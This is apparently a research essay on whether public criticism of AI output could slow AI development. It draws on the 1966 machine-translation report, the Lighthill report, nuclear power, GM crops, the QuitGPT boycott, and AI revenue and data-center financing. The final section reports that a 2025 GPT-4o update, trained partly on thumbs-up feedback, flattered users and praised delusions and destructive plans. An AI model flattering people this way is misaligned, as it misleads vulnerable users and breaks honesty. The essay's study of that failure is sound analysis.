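The committee's case on cost was more complicated. Machine translation with human editing cost the Air Force about $36 per thousand Russian words. Its own translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33, but the freelance service would have cost only $21.60. Unedited machine output was far cheaper, at $7.63, but it wasted the reader's time. The committee valued that time at $10 an hour and assumed that a thousand words took 0.08 hours to read in a human translation and 0.16 hours in a machine one. With *N* readers, the saving from using the machine, in dollars per thousand words, was:

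saving = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80 × N

Machine translation saved money when a document had 17 or fewer readers and lost money when it had more. One agency distributed about 90% of its translated documents in 175 copies each. If every copy had one reader, machine translation would lose about $126 per thousand words on those documents.

That assumption is a weak point in the calculation. Elsewhere in its report, the committee worried that agencies were translating material nobody read, and it recommended research to prevent this. If only a tenth of the 175 copies were read, the two methods would cost about the same. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of getting a text sooner.

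The evidence on editing was mixed too. In a small experiment, eight translators found correcting machine output harder than translating from scratch, six found it about the same and eight found it easier. Hutchins points out that the committee still stressed the negative side in its main text, quoting at length a physicist who had hated the work.

The committee's most damaging argument may have been that the government did not need machine translation, which would have been hard to rebut even if the programs had been much better. The freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. About 500 people were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington as looking for translation work, and the office had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee could not see why the government should spend heavily to mechanize "a small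 and already economically depressed industry".

### What the committee recommended and what followed

The committee still wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science that should not be judged by its immediate usefulness. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for this, spread over four or five centers. The committee also recommended practical work to make human translation faster and cheaper, including computer-made glossaries. In a West German test, translators without such a glossary took 66% longer on average than those with one.

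Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's committee on science policy, explained that Pierce had written a separate statement about funding because people feared that anyone who read the report on its own might cut off computational linguistics along with machine translation. Slocum (1984), in *Machine Translation*, reports that the government followed the report's recommendations except the one to increase long-term research on computational linguistics. By 1973, only three government-funded translation projects remained in the United States, and by late 1975 there were none.

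Hutchins wrote in 1996 that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years, and in 2001 that it virtually ended US research for more than a decade. *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014) gives about the same figure as the 2001 estimate. Both estimates can be right, because private money arrived before government money returned. The University of Texas, for example, ended its translation project in 1975 and revived it in 1978 with funding from the German company Siemens.

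The verdict also harmed the field's reputation. Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". When the University of Texas hired Jonathan Slocum to run its project in 1979, he had a thorough education in computer processing of language but knew virtually nothing about machine translation. In *Later Years*, he traces this ignorance to the report. Geoffrey Miller thought that moral disgust would drive researchers out of AI. In machine translation, a reputation for failure was enough to make the work embarrassing, at least among specialists, without any need for moral disgust.

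### How much the report itself changed

The sponsors had begun to lose confidence before the committee met. In a news article in *Science*, Nelson (1967) wrote that they had grown more pessimistic over the previous four or five years and reduced their spending. Projects or funding had ended at four universities before the report came out in 1966, so the report cannot have been the cause. The projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964.

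The spending figures in the committee's own appendix only partly fit Nelson's account. Air Force support did fall from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, but it jumped to just over $2 million in 1964, the year the Air Force's translation center came into full operation, before dropping to $680,000 in 1965. The appendix lists $19.8 million in total government spending over the decade, but Hutchins thinks the true amount for American research was nearer $12 million to $13 million, partly because much of the Air Force's money paid for computer equipment. The sponsors seem to have been losing interest unevenly, and the report probably made lasting a decline that they could have reversed.

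It is also unclear how much good the lost money would have done. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, thought the committee's conclusion was not strictly justified, since scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the European nuclear agency Euratom had chosen machine translation over human translation. But Troike still called the cut timely, because the existing projects had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the day could do. At Oak Ridge, 16 to 20 scientists regularly used unedited machine translations, too few to support a research field. They were satisfied because the machine was quick, though it was no cheaper than a human translator.

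Research continued in places that needed translation more. Canada had to publish in English and French, and the European Community had several official languages, whereas the US agencies mainly wanted Russian texts in English. A Montreal project started in 1970 produced Météo, a program that translated weather forecasts from 1976 onward. Research also continued in France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, although Hutchins says the report did harm in the Soviet Union and Europe too. Even the US Air Force bought a new system, Systran, in 1970 from a developer who had once worked at Georgetown. The European Commission bought a version in 1976.

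The method that eventually changed the field came from speech recognition. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers applied statistical techniques used there to the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. Their program worked out from existing translations which words tended to correspond, without any grammar rules. Almost half of the phrases it translated matched the official version or were acceptable alternatives. The approach needed large amounts of translated text in digital form and far better computers than those of 1966, so more money for the old projects might have brought good translation only a little closer.

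On the other hand, researchers at the RAND Corporation had been compiling statistics from Russian physics texts long before 1966, and with more people, the field might have returned to using such statistics sooner. The committee's criticism clearly slowed American research. Nobody knows how long it delayed good machine translation, but the delay was probably much shorter than the gap in funding.

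### The Lighthill report and the AI winters

AI itself received a similar judgment in Britain. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* describes the Science Research Council as the main funder of scientific research at British universities. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow, to help it decide which AI projects to support. Lighthill (1972) presented his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as the view of a lay person who had spent two months looking through the literature. He consulted about 50 people and later charged the council for 39 days of work.

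Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of automation for practical purposes, such as in factories, and of computer models that helped scientists understand the brain. He was most dismissive of the third part, which included building robots and was supposed to connect the other two. He also found disappointing results in the parts he approved of. In programs that prove mathematical theorems, for example, the number of possible steps grew so quickly with the size of the problem that a more powerful computer hardly helped.

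The council published the report in 1973 with several replies. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, largely agreed with it. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too quickly and had consulted too few experts. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy thought most AI researchers would not recognize their field in Lighthill's three categories.

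Many accounts treat the report as a major cause of the first *AI winter*, a sharp fall in funding for and interest in AI research. The historian Jon Agar complicates this account in *What is science for?* (2020), which found that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer on his supposedly independent report. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was already worried about costs. Agar also argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. The council had therefore chosen a reviewer likely to be hard on research that aimed at general intelligence with no particular use in mind.

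The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, wrote that other departments at Edinburgh resented the AI researchers, who attracted a lot of publicity and did little of the teaching. Some cuts and reorganization might have come there even without Lighthill's report. The report could still have mattered, because a council that wanted to spend less would find it easier with a famous mathematician's support. But it is hard to separate the effect of the criticism from that of the doubts that led the council to ask for it. The same is true of machine translation.

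Lighthill denied doing any damage. In a 1982 letter, he claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" by letting the university reorganize it and sideline Michie. By then the council had changed course. In October 1982, Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, a mathematician, reviewed AI research for it and called for a significant upgrade of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. The following year, the government started the Alvey Programme, a £350 million effort in advanced computing that included AI. Fear of falling behind Japan, which had announced a large computing project, did much to persuade ministers. British AI therefore had about ten lean years. American researchers remained ahead throughout, so the report affected the world's best systems less than it affected British AI.

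A second AI winter began in the late 1980s, and customers played a larger part in it than in the first. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by following hundreds of hand-written rules, and costly computers designed to run them. The programs proved expensive to maintain, and ordinary computers became good enough to replace the special ones. Sales collapsed, and government funding fell as well. Private money did not protect the field, because customers found out for themselves that the products were not worth the price.

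### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

Even opponents of nuclear power agreed that the stations produced electricity. Their objections concerned accidents, waste and weapons. In November 1978, Austrians voted by a margin of less than one percentage point against opening a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, and it never opened. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl explosion in the Soviet Union, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990.

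It is hard to tell how much of the worldwide slowdown came from fear, because reactors were also becoming more expensive. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang tried to separate the two by comparing the growth of nuclear power before and after Chernobyl in democracies and autocracies. If the only causes were reactor costs and cheaper competing fuels, construction should have slowed under both kinds of government. Fear should have slowed it more in democracies, where politicians need votes.

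Researchers have estimated that Chernobyl led to 389 fewer nuclear plants worldwide over the following 38 years, nearly all because of slower construction in democracies. About 440 reactors are operating today, so if the estimate is roughly right, the world might now have nearly twice as many if Chernobyl had not happened.

The comparison is imperfect because democracies and autocracies differ in many ways besides elections, including how quickly their demand for electricity was growing. In the United States, utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of 1978, more than seven years before Chernobyl and a few months before the accident at Three Mile Island. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity explain much of that. The figure of 389 also depends on guessing how many plants countries would have built over almost four decades without Chernobyl. It seems much more certain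 that opposition had a large effect than that this number is exactly right.

Opposition can also raise the cost of a nuclear plant. A utility that borrows billions to build a reactor pays interest whether or not the work goes ahead, so a lawsuit that stops construction for two years makes the plant more expensive even if the utility wins. New safety rules can force builders to redo finished work. Someone who looks only at the final bill for a cancelled plant would blame economics and miss the part opposition played in raising the cost.

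Nuclear power had many opponents in France too, but they had fewer ways to stop construction. A state-owned utility and a government committed to energy independence kept building reactors, which eventually supplied about 70% of the country's electricity.

### Genetically modified crops

Farmers quickly adopted genetically modified crops wherever governments allowed them. American farmers started planting them widely in 1996, and today more than 90% of the corn, soybeans and cotton they grow is modified. In Europe, the crops arrived just after a scandal over cattle disease had destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. The European Union approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004, and since then its farmers have grown hardly any except one type of insect-resistant corn. But European livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soy. Public hostility did much more to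 keep the crops out of Europe's fields than out of its food supply, and it did not stop companies from improving them for farmers elsewhere.

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of opposition concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman asked why India had not approved the rice, when a prototype had existed since about 2000. They estimated its health benefits and ordinary costs, and allowed for a cautious government waiting for more information before making a decision that would be hard to reverse. Even so, they found that waiting made sense only if the government saw a further cost of at least $199 million a year, which they took as a measure of the opposition's power. They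 estimated that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade.

This method counts whatever the model cannot otherwise explain as opposition, so it would attribute the rice's delay to opponents even if the causes were technical. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the causes were largely technical. Plant breeders in the Philippines were still struggling to produce versions that yielded as much as ordinary rice, and Stone and Glover found little evidence that activists had caused the delay. If they are right, the $199 million reflects the difficulty of breeding rice more than the effect of protest, at least for the earlier years.

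Opponents of Golden Rice had a clearer effect later. The Philippines approved the crop for planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after farmers' groups and environmental campaigners sued. By then breeders had a variety that farmers could grow, so the technical difficulties were not why planting stopped.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The table compares the conditions in which criticism or opposition slowed each technology with the position of AI today.

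| Case | Who paid | Public or private money | Paying users | Rival countries | Sites to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation, 1966 | Three agencies | Public | Very few | Soviet Union | None |
| British AI, 1973 | Mainly one research council | Public | Very few | United States | None |
| Nuclear power, after 1986 | Many utilities and governments | Both | Yes | Yes, but little need to build first | Power stations |
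| Modified crops, after 1998 | A few seed companies and public institutes | Mostly private | Farmers, though shoppers saw little benefit | Farm exporters in the Americas | Fields and test plots |
| AI, 2026 | Several large companies and their investors | Mostly private | Yes, in large numbers | United States and China | Data centers |

The conditions that made machine translation and British AI vulnerable to criticism of their quality mostly do not hold for AI now. In 1966, three agencies could end most of a country's machine translation research by following one committee's advice. AI today has far more sources of money, and the companies that fund it compete with each other, so if one stopped, the rest would have a reason to continue. These companies can also judge from sales and daily use whether the products work. A committee that called AI output slop would have to persuade people who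 already use and pay for it.

Criticism of AI's quality could still matter if the products that fund research turn out to be as bad as critics say. In the second AI winter, customers stopped buying because the systems cost more than they were worth, and customers today could do the same if they are disappointed enough. But the bad products would be the main cause. Criticism could speed up the disappointment only by persuading customers to look more closely or investors to leave sooner.

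Competition between countries does not always protect a technology from criticism. The CIA and the Department of Defense had strong reasons to keep up with the Soviet Union in 1966, yet the government cut funding for machine translation because its advisers thought that people did the job better. Britain cut AI funding in the 1970s despite the American lead, then reversed the cuts in the 1980s partly because of Japan's ambitions. Rivalry seems to help a technology mainly when funders believe that it works. Many funders now believe this about AI, so rivalry probably protects it more than it protected machine translation.

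AI is most like nuclear power in that it needs large, visible sites that opponents can block. A data center needs land, electricity and usually permission from local officials, and delays cost its owner money, as they do a utility. But AI companies have more choice about where to build, because a data center can train a model for users on another continent, while a power station has to connect to the grid that serves its customers. Austria's voters could keep nuclear power out of their country, but a county that rejects a data center may only move it to another state.

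Another difference is that European governments could keep modified crops out of their fields by withholding permission to plant them, whereas in most countries a company can release a new AI model without approval. Even if a country refused permission, the model could keep improving abroad, as the crops did. To slow the best systems the way Chernobyl slowed nuclear power, opponents would have to win in most of the places where companies could build them, including countries where the public has little say.

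## Whether dislike of AI products reduces the money for AI

People who dislike AI products might use them less or pay less for them. AI companies would then earn less, and they or their investors might spend less on data centers and chips. Complaints about slop could slow research this way without any protest or law. But any of these steps could fail. Users who switch from one chatbot to another do not reduce the industry's revenue, and a company that expects to earn more later can keep building even when this year's revenue disappoints.

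### What people say about AI-made work and what they pay for it

People tend to rate writing lower when they think AI produced it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Believing that AI was involved lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried to shrink the effect by making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing worked reliably. They collected the data between March 2023 and June 2024, when people were less used to AI writing.

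Low ratings cost an AI company money only if people also pay less. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with real money. In December 2024, they gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the participants that ChatGPT had written it and let the other half believe that Brown had. They then asked each person how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

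A computer then picked a price at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much paid the price and read the ending. This gives people a reason to answer honestly, because if they offer less than the ending is worth to them, they could miss it, and if they offer more, they could overpay.

The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, which would move a typical rating from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. But it changed the average offer, about 18 cents, by only 0.2 cents, and the time people would work by less than 2%. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. In this group, people who thought AI had written the story rated it half a standard deviation lower than those who thought Brown had, but offered about as much.

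The experiment has some limits. Participants had already read half the story, so the results are weak evidence about people who would never start one with an AI label. They also made their offers in private, whereas some people buy human-made work partly to show others what they value. And giving up a few cents of a bonus is quite different from choosing a novel in a shop.

Still, the result is a reason to give less weight to surveys about what people would pay. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they did not have to pay anything.

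An AI label may not always lower ratings either. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people very short stories with a human label, an AI label or no label, and found no reliable difference in enjoyment or perceived creativity. But with about 85 people per group, they had only about a 50% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one Abel and Johnson found.

All these experiments concern finished stories or other creative work, while AI companies mostly sell access to models. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 people compared answers from four unnamed models and bid for access to them. They had consistent tastes in style but did not bid significantly more for the models whose style they preferred. The sample is small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. But people who dislike a chatbot's prose can still pay for the chatbot because it helps with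 other tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

Label experiments also don't measure how people react to unlabeled AI work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) points out that they cannot show how people decide for themselves whether a machine made something. If the law required labels on all AI-made work, the penalty might affect sales of books and pictures more than it does now.

### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

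The largest recent boycott of an AI product was QuitGPT, which began in January 2026. Its supporters objected to OpenAI's politics more than to its products. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that they cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee that supports Donald Trump. Many more people joined at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War after its rival Anthropic declined one. QuitGPT is therefore evidence of what users did when many of them were angry, but not of how many would give up AI because of slop.

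Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives figures from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. On February 28, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT about four times as often as the day before. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% that day and another 5% the next. Part of the fall was probably an ordinary weekend dip, since the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier.

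US downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose at the same time, by 37% on February 27 and another 51% the next day. On March 2, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time. Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 28% on February 27 and 25% on February 28. ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users.

The organizers claimed 2.5 million signatures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, while ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users. If every signer had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or about 2.4% of its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), which had passed $25 billion by February. If OpenAI had then cut its compute by the same percentage, it would have fallen about ten days behind, assuming its compute grows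 2.5-fold a year. The true loss was almost certainly much smaller, because most ChatGPT users do not pay for it.

OpenAI kept growing after the boycott. In February, it announced just over 50 million individual subscribers. By December, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

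Many of the people who left ChatGPT seem to have moved to a rival. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* describes a campaign that urged people to switch to other chatbots. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed 2,439 Americans who were paying for both services at the end of 2025. Six months later, about 25% paid only for Claude and 5% only for ChatGPT. Most of the rest still paid for both, and only about 3% paid for neither.

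These people had chosen to pay for two chatbots, so they were unusually unlikely to give up AI. Among 40,857 subscribers who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude, about 20% had stopped paying by June. The published figures don't show where they went, and some may have left AI altogether. But other data also suggest that Claude was gaining customers. *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in card records for 28 million American consumers, the number paying for Claude rose by 75% between January and June.

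Lucy Atkinson, who studies advertising at the University of Texas, told NPR that boycotts work best when consumers have something else to switch to, according to MediaPost. That makes one AI company easier to boycott than AI as a whole. A user who switches from a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription to one for Claude is still paying a developer of frontier models.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

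Revenue at the two companies has grown quickly throughout the backlash. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It then took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose about 50% from the second quarter to the third, passing $10 billion for the first time (Webrazzi, 2026, *OpenAI'ın üç aylık geliri ilk kez 10 milyar doları aştı*).

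Anthropic's third quarter also suggests that complaints about quality can cost a company money. Its revenue grew by 45%, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to users' dislike of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and partly to the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is one writer's interpretation, and the same passage also mentions data retention problems and a possible seasonal dip. If it is right, a competitor gained from the criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue still rose from roughly $18 billion to $27 billion in three months.

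OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Competition, a shortage of compute or weaker demand could each explain this, and two months of figures are too few to show which did.

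OpenAI's total revenue and its investors' enthusiasm kept growing despite an earlier stall in Europe. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI's 'flatlining' subs in Europe*, reported Deutsche Bank's finding that spending on ChatGPT subscriptions in the main European markets had not grown for four months.

### Spending on data centers and chips

Companies have increased their capital spending (what they pay for long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips) even faster than before. The table uses Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* to show totals for the largest cloud companies.

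| Year | Capital spending | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | up 56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | up 73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | up 87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1.1 trillion | up about 42% |

In January, analysts expected companies to spend about $485 billion in 2026. By July they expected about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Analysts already knew in January that many Americans disliked AI, and QuitGPT and growing protests against data centers came in the months that followed. If the hostility reduced spending, something else increased it by much more.

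Spending has also depended little on how much AI products earn. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* estimated in spring 2026 that AI revenue covered only about 15% of capital spending on AI. Companies paid for much of the rest with profits from older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping. At that ratio, a 10% fall in AI revenue would directly remove only about 1.5% of the money for capital spending. A fall could reduce spending more by lowering what companies expect to earn later, since they are building for those future earnings.

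The older businesses can no longer pay for all of the AI spending. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. The companies have started to raise money elsewhere. According to The Decoder, Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares and Amazon sold bonds. FactSet (2026) describes a general turn to debt, share sales and leases.

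Investors' opinions therefore matter more than they did in 2025. If the five companies' capital spending kept growing by 70% a year and their cash from operations by 23%, then a year after spending overtook cash, they would have to find about 28% of their capital spending elsewhere. If they could not raise that money or take it from savings, their spending could grow only as fast as their cash, by 23% a year. This growth loss would be much larger than the ones in the earlier examples.

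### What investors and executives say about the backlash

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, thinks pessimism is already discouraging investment in AI. In a podcast interview that TechSpot reported on in January 2026, he complained that 90% of the messaging about AI was pessimistic or about the end of the world. "I think we're scaring people from making the investments in AI," he said, referring to investments that would make it safer and more useful. In March, he advised technology leaders that "warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

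Huang gave no figures, and Nvidia earns more when companies invest more in AI. Forecasts of capital spending then rose by half in six months, so he would have to argue that they would have risen further without the pessimism. Pessimism may have held back some spending, especially by cautious companies deciding whether to buy AI tools. Huang was also talking about predictions of catastrophe. Unlike complaints that AI output is slop, these can attract investors as well as scare them, because they imply that AI will become very powerful.

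Companies that want to sell shares have to warn buyers about the risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, told investors that there could be "restrictions or prohibitions" on the use of AI, or unrest, if people see it as very disruptive. The warning, as quoted in Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*, doesn't mention customers who find the products bad.

Lawyers list many unlikely dangers in S-1 filings so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. Anthropic's S-1 has about 94 pages of risks, including “catastrophic or existential risks to humanity” (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A warning about backlash therefore shows that lawyers thought backlash was possible, but is weak evidence of how likely it is. Investors still valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion when it went public in June.

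Axios concluded in May that the backlash did not seem to worry investors, who were still "raining money" on AI companies, but it also found some unease. Strategists at the bank Morgan Stanley said that community anger had been a major topic in their recent meetings with American investors, who were concerned mainly about lost jobs and electricity bills. The bank Jefferies told clients that opposition to data centers and some cancelled projects were "sapping confidence" among investors. Neither bank's concern was the quality of AI output. Investors seem to take opposition more seriously than insults about AI products, which makes sense if they can see that customers keep paying.

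### Whether a lack of money is holding AI back

Anthropic is a good test because it tried to borrow heavily while it was still fairly small. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies took on to build data centers and buy chips for Anthropic.

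About $34.5 billion of this pays for chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits when companies install these chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of that $30 billion. The other $4.5 billion doesn't have Broadcom's promise, and its lenders charged 8.5%, partly because they would be among the last to be repaid.

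Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, with Google promising to cover some of the losses. Lenders agreed to much of this financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's annualized revenue rose to $47 billion in May. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier AI compute. If lenders would take this risk when Anthropic was smaller, they should be willing to lend it more now that it is much larger.

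That conclusion may not apply to companies without backing from a company like Google or Broadcom. The Information called capital the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which build data centers and rent out computing power. These companies want to attract capital, but they also have less money of their own than Google. Epoch AI's evidence is more relevant to the leading labs.

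The labs have often had more trouble finding compute than finding customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic could not add servers fast enough to meet demand, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. If a customer quits in disgust, a company in that position can sell the freed compute to someone else. It loses almost no revenue until enough people quit to leave servers idle.

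### Why business customers matter more than public taste

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI to the company's early focus on business customers. Programmers can test whether Claude's code works, and employers can compare the subscription price with the hours saved, so neither group has much reason to care whether strangers call AI pictures slop.

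Public taste can still affect spending on AI indirectly, because a publisher or advertising agency whose customers avoid AI-made work has less reason to pay for AI. The label experiments are most relevant here. But this would affect creative products much more than coding tools, so AI companies might put more of their effort into coding, and a model that is better at coding can also help with AI research.

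OpenAI depends more on the public than Anthropic does. If each of ChatGPT's 100 million paying users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, almost half of OpenAI's revenue. This is a rough estimate, because some plans cost less and others more. ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached a pace of $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). A boycott of all chatbots would therefore hurt OpenAI much more than Anthropic.

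Anthropic is vulnerable in a different way because its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Those customers could not end AI research the way three agencies ended most American work on machine translation, but if a few of their executives decided that Claude was not worth the price, they could hurt Anthropic more than millions of annoyed readers could. They would probably base that decision on the results their own companies got from Claude.

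A fall in share prices would be more dangerous. If Alphabet's share price halved, the company would have to sell twice as many shares to raise another $85 billion. AI companies also pay their researchers with shares. Axios reports that 600 OpenAI employees recently sold $6.6 billion of stock, or $11 million each on average. If the stock lost much of its value, OpenAI would have to pay more cash or risk losing people.

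Slightly higher interest rates would matter less than lenders refusing to lend at all. Raising the rate on the $24 billion of chip debt from 5.75% to 8.5% would add $660 million a year in interest, about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand but has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. It can keep those promises only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money.

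The guarantees might not help much in such a crisis. Broadcom and Google have other sources of income, but both also profit from AI, so investors who lost confidence in AI would probably trust their guarantees less. PIMCO, a large bond investor, says recent very large bond sales have started to test how much long-term AI debt investors will buy. It counts $822 billion in future lease payments that the large cloud companies have promised but not yet recorded on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February.

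Vanguard's figures also show capital spending leveling off after 2027, at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. Forecasters may be wrong again, as they were in January 2026. But if spending levels off because companies have borrowed all they can, even a small loss of confidence would force them to build less. Public hostility could then reduce compute, which it does not do while lenders are still competing to finance data centers.

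## How developers use complaints about quality

Customers who cancel a chatbot subscription reduce the company's revenue, while those who stay and complain tell it what to fix. Complaints about quality could therefore speed up AI development, as long as developers can use them to train models. This is much easier with complaints about wrong answers than with complaints about dull essays.

### From a complaint to a training target

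A developer can learn almost nothing from the complaint "This is slop." Armin Ronacher, a programmer quoted in Willison's *41 posts tagged “slop”*, was tired of confused, AI-written bug reports about the coding tool Pi. He listed what a useful report contains: the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened instead and the exact error message. With those details, a programmer can reproduce the fault and later check that it is fixed.

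AI developers need the same details from complaints about a model. They also need many examples, because a model can learn the answer to one question without learning anything general.

*On Slop*, an essay by a blogger who drafts posts with Anthropic's Claude, describes how to teach a model a new skill. The developer picks something the model does badly and builds a test the model currently fails, with a score that rises as its output improves. Next the developer tries standard techniques, such as making the model criticize and revise its own drafts, and keeps whatever raises the score. If the test is hard to cheat, the developer can also use it to train the model.

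The author tried this after readers noticed sloppy language in earlier posts. One reader wrote to the author about a paragraph which argued that someone as accomplished as Arnold Schwarzenegger should hardly exist. The author reduced the paragraph to its main claims and had a model write five new versions. An AI grader then picked one as the best, but it was worse than the original.

In a blind comparison of human paragraphs with AI rewrites, the author preferred the human version 90% of the time, while the AI grader rated it higher only 5% of the time. If a company trained a model to score well with that grader, the model's prose would get worse. The author suspects that the grader was trained on prose like the AI rewrites and so wrongly rates it as good writing.

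The author then replaced the grader with two narrower checks. A simple program counted telltale words and patterns from a fixed list, and a panel of AI critics each looked for one kind of bad reasoning. The model rewrote any sentence the panel flagged, and the system rejected any edit that raised the count.

In a blind test on 40 other paragraphs, the author clearly preferred the results to an ordinary AI rewrite and liked them about as often as the human originals. The author was the only judge, and the experiments cost about $300 in a month. The author did not train a model with these checks, so the checks improved some paragraphs but did not change the model.

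### The flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI changed its training in response to complaints about an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

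OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During part of its training, a model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI thinks that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. If OpenAI is right, user feedback helped cause the fault that users then complained about.

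OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier, because some of its expert testers said the new model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called that decision wrong.

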